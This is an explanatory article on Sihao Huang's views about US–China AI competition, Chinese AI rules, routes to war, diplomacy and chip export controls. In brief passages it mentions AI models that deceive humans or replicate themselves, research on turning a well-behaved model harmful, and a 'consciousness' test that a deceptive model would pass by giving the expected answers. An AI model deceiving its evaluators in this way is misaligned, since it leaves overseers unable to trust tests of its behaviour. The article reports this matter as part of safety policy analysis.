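# Sihao Huang on US–China AI competition, war risk and compute governance

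## Sihao Huang's career and his picture of Chinese AI in 2024

Sihao Huang researches artificial intelligence (AI) and semiconductor policy, with a focus on China. He is a doctoral student in politics at the University of Oxford, and in 2024 he was also a technology and security policy fellow at RAND, an American policy research organisation. His public work covers US–China rivalry over AI, American limits on chip sales to China, and how likely the two governments are to agree on safety rules.

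Huang came to policy from engineering. He studied physics and electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with a minor in political science. According to MIT Physics' *Six MIT students named 2023 Schwarzman Scholars*, he had already founded a spacecraft company, and he worked on the design of quantum processors before turning to elections and Chinese foreign policy. He also looked into AI and surveillance during an undergraduate year at Oxford, according to the Marshall Scholarship's *Sihao Huang* page. He spent 2022–23 in Beijing as a Schwarzman Scholar, on a one-year master's programme at Tsinghua University, where he researched China's semiconductor industrial policy, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Sihao Huang* page. ChatGPT came out during that year, so he could talk to Chinese engineers who were short of chips and watch officials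 hurry to write rules for chatbots. Few people who write about Chinese AI in English have both that experience and hardware training.

In 2024 he described himself as working in US policy. His Oxford profiles mention no government post, and his department's page, *Sihao Huang* (Oxford DPIR), still listed him as a doctoral student in 2026.

Most of his published views are in an article, a paper and an interview. *China goes on the offensive in the chip war* (Huang and Drexel, 2023), which he wrote with Bill Drexel for *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023, discusses China's response to American chip restrictions. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), from March 2024, proposes that cloud companies help governments enforce AI rules. Huang is the fourth of its eight authors, who note that they do not necessarily all agree with every claim in it. The fullest statement of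 his own opinions is *Sihao Huang on the risk that US–China AI competition leads to war*, a July 2024 interview of nearly two and a half hours with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours.

### Chinese AI in mid-2024

Much of what Huang says concerns *compute*, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. It comes mostly from specialised chips, and Heim and colleagues describe data centres that hold tens of thousands of them. A *frontier model* is an AI model that is at or near the most capable available at the time. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it.

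In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Huang estimated that Chinese language models were about a year and a half to two years behind. He based this on GPT-4, which he thought OpenAI had trained in the middle or at the end of 2022. Several Chinese systems were close to matching it by the time of the interview. This method is slightly unfair to the Chinese labs, because it counts from when OpenAI trained its model to when they released theirs. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the lag from release to release is about fifteen months.

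The Chinese claims had become more believable over the previous year. In 2023 the search company Baidu said its Ernie Bot matched GPT-4 on some benchmarks, but users found that it did not. By mid-2024 Huang could name Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's GLM, Moonshot's Kimi and DeepSeek-V2 as approaching that level. He thought the best Chinese open-weight models were as good as the Western ones, while closed American models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 remained ahead.

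Four or five Chinese companies were each training a GPT-4-class model on whatever chips they had, and cutting prices by 90 to 99 per cent to undercut one another. Huang found it odd that so many firms were trying, since one might expect a communist state to pool its scarce chips for one very large training run.

Huang rated Chinese researchers highly and thought that a lack of compute was the main thing holding Chinese labs back. In Beijing in 2023, he heard from engineers who were combining old and new Nvidia processors, Huawei chips and even gaming cards, and rewriting the drivers to make them work. These systems crashed every few days and lost the training run's progress. A year later, the labs had enough hardware, largely imported from Nvidia, to train models at the level of GPT-4. He left open whether they could train the next generation, for which American companies were discussing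 clusters costing $10 billion to $100 billion.

Huang illustrated the problem with a story from Jeff Ding's newsletter on Chinese AI. Before OpenAI released its video generator, Sora, researchers linked to Tsinghua had published a paper with an idea very close to the one behind it. They had prioritized images over video because images needed less computing power. They also lacked the data and infrastructure to turn the idea into a leading product, whereas OpenAI had built these up over several earlier products.

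Huang did, however, place Chinese firms at the frontier of computer vision. He mentioned SenseTime software that can follow a person through a city from camera to camera by clothing or gait, without seeing the face. Police demand is part of the reason for the firms' strength. Huang cited "AI-tocracy", a paper by the economist Martin Beraja, which describes a feedback loop in which Chinese police buy more AI surveillance after local unrest, the surveillance makes further protest less likely, and the contracts give the firms money and government data to improve their products. Huang worried that rulers, who normally have to keep many officials and police content to stay in power, would have fewer people to please if they could automate repression.

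Huang saw one narrow way for China to pull ahead. In his scenario, GPT-5 disappoints, adding compute stops bringing worthwhile gains, and American investors lose interest, sending the United States into an "AI winter", a long slump in funding. Chinese firms, meanwhile, are making money from AI in shops, factories and public services. That money pays for research into other methods, one of which eventually succeeds without needing so much compute. He thought Chinese labs had some reason to look for such methods, since they could not hope to outspend the Americans on chips, and he pointed to their long-standing work on brain-inspired computing. A report summary from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lends some support to this part of his argument. It describes senior Chinese scientists who think it unwise to pursue human-level AI by a single route, and a Chinese research portfolio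 that is diversified partly for that reason. Still, Huang said he would not bet on China getting there first.

### The gap since then

Huang also said in 2024 that China was not catching up very fast. Within months, that judgement looked wrong. In November 2024 Alibaba and DeepSeek released reasoning models that by some measures rivalled OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had made a similar misjudgement. Booth reported in *How China Is Advancing in AI Despite U.S. Chip Restrictions* (2025) that Schmidt put the American lead at two to three years in May 2024, but by November said he was shocked. Lennart Heim, the lead author of the cloud paper, gave a more careful assessment. He told Booth in January 2025 that Chinese models might now match the best open American models, but that the open American models trailed the top closed ones by about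 a year.

American officials later described a smaller gap. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told senators that a comfortable lead in 2020 had begun to close significantly by 2024, according to The Star's *White House adviser calls for US to defend its AI lead* (2025). Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said people had believed Chinese models were years behind until DeepSeek showed they were only months behind. Both men were arguing for more exports of American AI technology, and a close race helped their case, so their figures should be treated with some caution. There is little doubt that the gap narrowed, though, and by January 2026 TIME had published an article titled *How China Caught Up on AI*.

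In late 2026 the most capable public models are still American and the best Chinese ones are some months behind, so "caught up" is too strong for the frontier. Among open-weight models, the Chinese ones lead. Huang's estimate of a year and a half to two years was fair for mid-2024, perhaps slightly generous to the Americans. It is now much too large.

Chinese labs narrowed the gap without an American AI winter and without abandoning large language models, contrary to what Huang had expected. One explanation is that they got more out of the chips they had. Tencent trained its Hunyuan-Large model on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that the United States still allowed into China, and the model beat Meta's strongest Llama 3.1 on several benchmarks. Ritwik Gupta, who studied the case at Berkeley, attributed the result to better software. Huang had praised this skill in Chinese engineers but seems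 to have underrated how much it would help them.

A less flattering explanation is copying. In April 2026 Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, according to Fox Business' *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft*. In 2024 Huang had described two ways China could obtain frontier capability without developing it, by downloading open American models or by stealing the parameters of closed ones. Distillation is a third way, and it works on closed models without stealing their parameters. How much of the catch-up it explains is disputed. If it explains a lot, the small gap is weaker evidence that Chinese labs could take the lead, because a lab that learns from another's outputs needs that other lab to be ahead.

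Huang's view that chips were the main constraint on Chinese AI has held up better than his estimate of how fast it would progress. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* still ranks chip shortages as the greatest threat to China's aims in AI, and describes ByteDance and Alibaba training models on American chips in data centres in third countries.

### Rules from the internet censor

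Huang agreed that China regulates AI more tightly than the United States does, but he warned against making too much of this common reason for doubting that China will win an AI race. The rules with real force came from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which censors the internet, and their main purpose was to control information.

The CAC's first set of rules covered recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what each user sees. Party officials were used to choosing the day's headlines themselves, but the news app Toutiao was showing every reader something different. The rules put such systems under the CAC's supervision and introduced a security report, voluntary at that point, in which companies describe how their algorithms work. They also addressed delivery workers' lack of protection against the platforms whose algorithms governed their pay.

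Rules on "deep synthesis", or deepfakes, followed in 2022. Users of image generators had to register with their real identities. Providers had to watermark the output and filter requests, and they could log illegal requests under the user's identity number. Huang thought it was reasonable to protect people from faked likenesses, but he found the logging frightening.

The rules on generative AI came a few months after ChatGPT, much faster than anything in Washington or London. The draft required models to respect socialist values, training data to be accurate, objective and diverse, and systems able to sway public opinion to undergo a safety review. It also required companies to retrain any model that produced forbidden content, as well as filter its output. After industry objected, the CAC removed some of the most onerous demands. Huang saw this as a sign of lighter regulation, which he linked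 to a weak economy and officials' worry about falling behind. He noted that the Chinese state also invests in AI companies, buys from them and supplies them with compute.

For catastrophic risk, the scope of these rules matters more than their strictness. They apply only to models that a company offers to the public, so they don't cover a laboratory that trains a dangerous model and keeps it in-house. Huang thought this was deliberate, because Beijing did not want anything to hinder its developers. Much of the wording is also too vague to check. For example, nobody can verify that a training set is "true". In practice, companies get into trouble after a public scandal or when an agency decides to investigate.

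### Ministries, standards and safety research

Huang most wanted Western officials to stop making the mistake of treating China as a single actor. The CAC had the strongest powers. The Ministry of Science and Technology had written ethics principles, was relatively friendly to safety, and sent its vice-minister to the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wanted AI to spread through the economy, and its think tank, CAICT, wrote evaluation standards. The National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning body, was also responsible for some AI policy. Officials at several of these bodies told visitors that theirs was the lead agency. Huang concluded that Chinese policy was still easy to influence, and he based his proposals on working with Beijing on that conclusion.

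The best evidence for his optimism was a document from TC260, a Chinese standards committee. In it, the committee told AI providers to pay special attention to whether their systems could deceive humans or replicate or modify themselves, and to what those systems could do in cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Western safety researchers worry about the same things. But Huang acknowledged that the standard was not directly enforceable.

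Chinese safety research was similarly mixed. Most of the money went into stopping models from saying things the Communist Party dislikes, because a single joke about Xi Jinping could put a company out of business. The techniques overlap with those that Western labs use to make models behave, and the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which helped researchers include other concerns under the same heading. Some of the results were good, and Huang singled out the Shanghai AI Laboratory for papers on how an attacker might combine open models to produce harmful content and how to turn a well-behaved model into a harmful one. Other work was weak. CAICT had published a test for "AI consciousness" that looked for hostility to humanity and appeals for rights, but it relied largely on questioning the model, so a deceptive model would pass by giving the right answers.

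There was also high-level concern about more extreme risks. The Wire China reports that the scientist Gao Wen led a Politburo study session on AI in 2018 and wrote an influential paper in 2021 on the possible catastrophic consequences of unchecked work on human-level AI. Huang wanted to see what he called costly signals, meaning sacrifices of growth or capability for safety. He had seen none from Chinese officials and few from anyone else, including the top AI laboratories.

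Huang expected China to pass a national AI law. Scholars there were circulating drafts, and some of these scholars were in regular contact with British and American researchers. He also thought a country behind the frontier would give up little by regulating it. His one reservation was that the leadership might hesitate over anything that slowed development. That is roughly what happened. The State Council, China's cabinet, had listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan. In August 2025 it issued opinions on an "AI Plus" action, which call for using AI across the economy. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) places them among the broad guidance documents behind Beijing's technology policy. Using AI across the economy was the part of Huang's narrow path that did not depend on an American slump.

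## How an AI race could lead to war, and how he would prevent it

Huang described two ways AI competition could lead to war between the United States and China. In the first, both militaries hand decisions to unreliable machines because they are fast. In the second, one country attacks because it expects AI to make the other permanently dominant. 80,000 Hours put the risk of war in the interview's title, but these arguments take up only a small part of the interview, and Huang gave no probability for either scenario.

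He also did not discuss Taiwan as a place where a war might start, mentioning it only as the home of much of his family and as a maker of advanced chips. This is a large omission, because in May 2026 Xi Jinping warned Donald Trump that mishandling Taiwan could provoke "an extremely dangerous situation", according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Huang's argument is about what AI adds to the danger of war, so it can't be used to estimate the overall danger.

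### Fast weapons and a first strike

Both routes begin with a *race dynamic*, in which each side rushes or cuts safety because it expects the other to. Huang's example of the first route is a weapon that reacts in a second or less, where a human would need minutes, but sometimes kills its own users or people it was not aiming at. Neither country wants such a weapon, but if China fields one, the United States may feel forced to follow. The same pressure applies to automating more of the chain of command. This route leads to war when a system eventually malfunctions and starts a fight that nobody ordered.

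The second route needs far more capable AI. Huang asked listeners to imagine 2040, with AI systems close to matching people in almost every domain, including AI research. The hardware used to train them is large enough to run them on a vast scale. Whoever switches them on may set off an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in AI capability once AI systems do AI research themselves. If the Americans are about to do this, a Chinese leader might conclude that the United States will dominate the rest of human history, and launch nuclear weapons while there is still time. Huang also worried that China might start the process without consulting anyone.

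The first route is easier to believe, since it requires only ordinary military competition and faulty software. The second requires a leader who would rather fight a nuclear war than live under American dominance, even though American missile submarines would survive the attack and could retaliate. Huang acknowledged that this is a very particular circumstance. His broader claim, that sudden shifts in power make international politics unstable, is much less unusual.

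### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Huang compared the race to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He gave no numbers, so the payoffs below are only an illustration. The American payoff comes first in each pair, and higher numbers are better.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
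| **US restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back, so it should race. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it should still race. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy. China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

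One way out is to penalize racing. Suppose a country that races loses 2 points, because it forfeits a trade deal or because inspectors catch it breaking an agreement. Racing then yields 2 against a restrained rival and −1 against a racing one, while restraint yields 3 and 0, so restraint becomes the dominant strategy. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if it were certain. But if inspectors catch only half of all violations, a penalty of 2 averages only 1, and the incentive to hold back disappears.

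The model fits one of Huang's two routes better than the other. Modest penalties might be enough for automated weapons, but the payoff for racing alone to an intelligence explosion could be enormous. If that payoff were 20 instead of 4, a penalty of 2 would still leave the lone racer with 18, far more than the 3 for mutual restraint. Trade concessions are unlikely to make up the difference.

Huang said that the two sides race because they can't trust each other, but trust doesn't help in a true prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice even against a rival who is certain to hold back. Trust matters in what game theorists call a stag hunt, where each side would prefer joint restraint to racing alone, perhaps because the technology is dangerous to its owner. The race for the unreliable weapon Huang describes may well be a stag hunt, in which case dialogue and reassurance could do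 a lot of good by themselves. If it's a prisoner's dilemma, they won't do much without penalties and inspections.

### Three ways to avoid a race

Huang's first way of avoiding a race is for the United States to be so far ahead of China that the two aren't competing closely. He credited American *export controls*, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, with creating a large enough lead for the United States to regulate its own AI without worrying that China would catch up.

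His second proposal is for the two governments to coordinate. They would compare their views of the risks while the gap still existed and commit not to race if it closed. They could link AI to other issues, so that cheating in one area has consequences in another. They could also develop technical methods of verification, which might show whether the other side is training a system above an agreed threshold or whether a system has particular capabilities.

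The third way, which he thought people underrate, is to convince the rival that losing would not be so bad. If Beijing believed that the United States would share the benefits of advanced AI, it would have less reason to reorganise its economy around catching up. Huang suggested binding commitments to share windfall profits. But when Rodriguez asked for a concrete signal that would reassure the Chinese government, Huang talked about giving developing countries access to AI and helping them use it. That might win support in Africa or South-East Asia, but it seems unlikely to calm a leader in Beijing who fears permanent subordination.

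The first way is in tension with Huang's own first-strike scenario. It aims for an overwhelming American lead, and in that scenario a Chinese leader considers attacking because the United States is about to gain one.

Huang's best defense is that he never proposed relying on dominance alone. Under his plan, the United States would use the time its lead provides to work on safety, negotiate and make promises to share. He also proposed that several countries share control of the "button" that starts an intelligence explosion, so that nobody could press it without agreement. China would have much less reason to strike first if it had a veto. A close race is also dangerous, because either side would risk falling behind if it slowed down.

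This reply works only if the promises are believable. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a rising state may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but once it is strong nobody can hold it to the promise, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now. A promise to share the benefits after an intelligence explosion has the same problem. The shared button is better, because it binds the leader before the balance shifts. But it would require the United States to share the decision it had worked hardest to control alone, and Huang did not explain why it would agree.

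### Sabotage before missiles

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence on a similar fear. They argue that a state that sees a rival seeking AI dominance will try to wreck the project, first with spying and covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks, and perhaps eventually by bombing data centres. Because every major power can do this to the others, they expect none to succeed in a bid for dominance. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

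Their ladder makes Huang's scenario more realistic in one respect, because a frightened government has many options short of nuclear war and would presumably try them first. Unlike Huang, they think the threat of preventive attack could keep the peace.

For that to work, each side has to recognise when the other is about to cross the line. A nuclear missile launch is hard to miss, but the decisive advance in AI might be a better algorithm running in a data centre that looks unchanged. A government could strike too late, or attack over a false alarm. The history of preventive strikes also gives the theory limited support. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and held back. States have mostly attacked rivals that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so China might doubt that it could safely sabotage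 an American project, and the Americans might doubt that it would try. The theory does support one part of Huang's case, that an open drive for supremacy invites attack.

### Should the United States simply win?

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a strong case for winning in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He expected that AI able to outperform almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips. If China can get those chips, both countries will have such systems, and China may be able to direct more of its talent and money towards military uses. If it can't, the United States and its allies will lead, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, he added, a temporary lead might become durable.

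This plan is attractive because it doesn't depend on Beijing keeping its word. It also avoids a weakness in Huang's second way, since nobody has yet shown that one government can reliably check what another is training. The Trump administration takes a similar view. In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

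But Huang imagines a Chinese leader who would go to war to prevent the durable lead that Amodei hopes for. Such a lead has also been hard to achieve, since the best Chinese models are now only months behind. And a lead in language models would not stop either military from fielding fast, unreliable weapons. Winning may well be better than losing, but the plan does little to address the danger just before one side wins.

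### Is China racing at all?

Other specialists doubt that China is running the race Americans imagine. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, said on the podcast Your Undivided Attention that a government that had a few million leading chips and wanted an AI version of the Manhattan Project would probably not tell local officials across the country to put AI into health care and manufacturing. Selena Xu said in the same episode that talk of a "machine god", common around San Francisco, is missing in China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also finds it hard to call the rivalry a race. A listing for his May 2026 interview, Metacast's *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, describes China as focused on practical uses, efficiency and wide deployment, while the United States puts general AI and superintelligence first.

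Alvin Wang Graylin goes further in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, rejecting as "complete BS" the claim that China would press on and win if America slowed down. If he is right, much of the supposed prisoner's dilemma is an American misreading, and the United States could safely show more restraint than it thinks.

Huang's own observations partly support this view. He said many Chinese labs saw themselves as building products "rather than building God", and that an average engineer at Google DeepMind probably worried more about OpenAI and Anthropic than about Baidu. But he also described anxious engineers in Shenzhen and a government intent on "winning" in technology. Some Chinese companies have grander aims than building products. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards artificial superintelligence.

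Sheehan's inference about the Chinese state is persuasive, but it describes current priorities, which Beijing could change quickly if it came to see general AI as decisive.

Huang's second scenario could happen even if China isn't racing. Its leaders would only have to believe that the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage, and they might find that especially alarming if China had made little effort to keep up.

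### Why China matters from behind

Huang thought that China would matter to AI safety even if it stayed behind the frontier. Besides downloading or stealing American models, it could build its own dangerous systems, since some of these need little compute. Biological design tools, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, are orders of magnitude smaller than the largest language models, and a specialised hacking agent might be small too. China could misuse such systems, or a Chinese developer could release them for anyone to download.

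Bessent's complaint about Chinese models in cyberattacks suggests that this last worry was justified. In 2024 Huang worried mostly about capability flowing from American labs to China. Chinese developers now lead in open-weight models, so capability also flows in the other direction.

### What Huang proposed, and what came of it

Huang wanted China to create a counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in countries such as Britain and the United States. It would coordinate safety work at home and serve as a point of contact for foreign officials. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest describe it in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) as a coalition of existing organisations that mainly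 represented China abroad. The association provided the point of contact Huang wanted but lacked the central authority he had in mind.

He also hoped Chinese companies would adopt an expanded version of the voluntary commitments American labs had made to the White House, including outside testing and more safety research. He wanted the United States to adopt useful Chinese commitments in return. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments under a Chinese industry alliance. These resembled Western pledges, but were not part of the exchange Huang had hoped for.

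Huang wanted compatible standards to prepare for a treaty that was not yet possible. If the two countries' rules were already similar, they would be easy to join later. China's standards committee moved somewhat in this direction in September 2025, when a new version of its non-binding AI safety framework covered loss of human control.

Huang put a lot of faith in *track two dialogues*, policy meetings between non-officials of two countries. He was helping to run one on AI but could not discuss it. Such meetings can spread ideas among researchers, let participants work out details that officials later adopt, or introduce influential people to each other before a crisis. He cited a long-running Brookings series on military AI, and a meeting at Ditchley in England where scientists from several countries called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. The effect of such dialogues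 is hard to measure. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a subject close to the Brookings talks, but this doesn't show that the talks led to the agreement.

Official contact has grown the most. American and Chinese officials met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and AI was discussed again at the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026. A Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima described an agreement to talk about AI safety protocols. Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and saw strategic competition as unchanged. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and credited the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

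The two governments then held a first AI dialogue within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a second summit, in Washington that September, they agreed to make the dialogue regular and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. The channel is close to what Huang had asked for when he said each side should know whom to call. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

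Before the third summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had already said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead. After the summit, Bessent announced that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. This pledge directly addresses Huang's first route to war, but Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

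Xi's support for human control is less of a concession than it may appear because, as Huang had pointed out, China's Global AI Governance Initiative already called for it in October 2023. Huang thought security concerns like this were the best ground for cooperation because they matched the Communist Party's own interests. He also warned in 2024 that AI diplomacy was in a honeymoon period and could become dialogue for its own sake. The 2026 agreements give officials more ways to talk, but the announced terms include no inspections and no penalty for racing. They also leave each government free to start an intelligence explosion without asking the other.

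## China's chipmaking and US export controls

Huang hoped an American lead would prevent a race, and that lead rests largely on chips. China makes huge numbers of ordinary chips but few of the advanced ones that frontier models need, and since 2022 the United States has tried to stop it from buying advanced chips abroad. In 2024 Huang expected this to hold China back for several years, but he was much less sure about the period from about 2030.

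### How chipmakers print a chip

Chipmakers call each generation of their technology a *process node* and name it in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. A smaller number means a newer generation, which packs more transistors into the same area, but the number no longer measures any particular part of the chip. Chipmakers use the newest, or *leading-edge*, nodes to make the processors in phones and AI data centres. They use older nodes to make *legacy* chips, such as the sensors and power switches in an electric car. Many missiles also use legacy chips.

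A lithography machine prints the circuit by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer details. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. With DUV, a factory can still make 7-nanometre chips by splitting one layer of the circuit across several exposures. But each exposure takes time and has to line up with the others, so costs rise and the *yield*, the share of chips that work, tends to fall.

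Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Huang told 80,000 Hours that lasers in the machines hit droplets of tin tens of thousands of times a second, turning them into plasma that emits EUV light. Almost perfectly flat mirrors focus the light onto a wafer that accelerates as fast as a fighter jet. A machine costs about $150 million, and the latest model costs more than $300 million.

Huang put the Western cost of developing EUV at $10 billion to $20 billion, which China could afford. Replacing the suppliers would be harder. Huang said China would have to reproduce "not just a single machine, but an entire advanced economy". Making the mirrors, for example, requires polishing machines, which need bearings and other precision parts that German and Japanese firms make better than Chinese firms do.

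### What China's money had bought by 2024

By Huang's count, China's national chip fund, the Big Fund, had put more than $100 billion into the industry over three rounds. Provinces and cities added their own funds, each hoping to host a Chinese equivalent of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

Some of this money disappeared. The city of Wuhan backed a company called HSMC, which promised 5- and 7-nanometre chips. Huang recalled that one founder had only a primary school education and the other, he thought, had sold alcohol. HSMC unveiled an ASML machine at a ceremony, used it to get a bank loan, and went bankrupt, costing the city between $2 billion and $8 billion. A corruption purge of people around the Big Fund followed. Beijing then launched a third, larger round of funding, which Huang took as a sign of how determined it was.

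The spending worked well for legacy chips. Labour is cheaper in China, and a carmaker there can develop its chips with a nearby supplier. At the leading edge, Chinese factories could make 7-nanometre chips, a technology other countries reached in 2018. Huang compared the best Chinese AI processors to Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. Quantity was a bigger problem, because China's output of wafers at 7 nanometres or below was probably between a tenth and a hundredth of what the rest of the world made.

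He expected this limit to last because Chinese factories depended on machines they had imported before the rules tightened. The factories might move to 5 nanometres, but at low yields. In the longer term, he thought China might build its own EUV machine or find a way to do without one. The industry had chosen EUV over X-rays, ion beams and electron beams in the late 1990s, and a country shut out of EUV has good reason to reconsider those alternatives.

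### Separate policies for old and new chips

Huang and Bill Drexel had already argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States needed separate policies for advanced and legacy chips. They warned that China was making better advanced processors than Washington had expected and was moving to dominate the market for legacy chips, which could leave parts of American infrastructure and industry dependent on a rival.

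For advanced chips, they supported the Biden administration's "small yard, high fence" approach of strict controls on a short list of technologies. They wanted the government to close loopholes and extend the controls to the technologies used to make the chips. They thought it impractical to contain China in legacy chips, and proposed buying from allied countries and screening Chinese chips for security risks. They also wanted public investment in American chip design.

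This division makes sense because an export control works when a few friendly countries supply something China can't replace, such as EUV machines. Nobody has that kind of leverage over legacy chips. The US revised its rules on advanced chips six days after the article appeared, too soon for the article to have caused the change.

### The rules from 2022 to 2024

The United States had restricted sales to particular Chinese companies, such as Huawei, since about 2018, and had worked with the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of China. On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export rules, went much further. It restricted many more chipmaking tools and stopped Nvidia from selling China its best AI chips, the A100 and H100.

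The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing speed and *interconnect bandwidth*, the speed at which chips exchange data. Labs train large models on thousands of linked chips, so officials expected slow links to prevent very large training runs. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but were otherwise similar to the restricted chips, and Chinese engineers found ways to train efficiently on them. According to Huang, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models, which he rated near GPT-4, were trained on H800s.

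In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by dropping the interconnect test and adding one for *performance density* (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). BIS also required a licence for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was legal under the new limits.

### Why the H20 was legal and still useful

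The 2023 rule uses two measures. *Total processing performance* (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Nvidia's specifications give these results:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 989 | 148 |
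| TPP (operations × 16) | 15,824 | 2,368 |
| Chip area (mm²) | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density (TPP ÷ area) | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 |

According to the legal publisher Mondaq, the stricter tier covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The H100 far exceeds both limits. BIS reviewed applications to sell such chips to China with a presumption of denial.

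A lower tier covered weaker chips, which sellers had to report to the government before exporting. According to the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily, a chip falls into this tier if its TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density between 1.6 and 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density between 3.2 and 5.92. The H20's TPP is 32 points too low for the first condition and its density about 0.3 too low for the second, almost certainly by design.

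The density test prevents companies from evading the rule by combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one, a tactic the law firm Wiley describes in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. If Nvidia split the H100 design into four chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 threshold. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and the rule would still apply.

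Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, and the H20 has more of it than the H100. A language model writes its answer one *token*, or piece of a word, at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them at most 48 times a second and an H20 57 times, so the H20 can be faster for a single user. Its advantage shrinks when many users share a chip, because the chip can then work on several answers each time it reads the parameters. For training, where processing speed matters most, a lab would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100.

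### What Huang wanted the controls to do

Huang supported the controls because they slowed Chinese AI and allowed more time for safety work, but he insisted that they were not meant to damage China's economy. He thought Chinese companies should still be able to buy chips for shopping apps and TikTok, while the controls kept them from gaining capabilities that threaten human rights or American security.

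He admitted that this line is hard to draw. An H20 that runs a shopping assistant cheaply can also run a surveillance system or a hacking agent. Newer reasoning models also do much more of their computing while they answer, so a rule aimed at training misses more than it did in 2023. Huang therefore wanted officials to keep revising the rules as China adapted.

### Do controls preserve the lead or help China catch up?

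Critics think the controls give Huawei customers it could not otherwise have won. Before the rules, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China. If that money goes to Huawei, it pays for better chips, and Chinese programmers learn to write for Huawei's hardware instead of Nvidia's. China could eventually have a complete industry of its own and sell to the rest of the world. Jensen Huang (not Sihao Huang), who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He had an obvious commercial interest, but the critics' reasoning is plausible, and Sihao Huang's remarks on alternatives to EUV support part of it.

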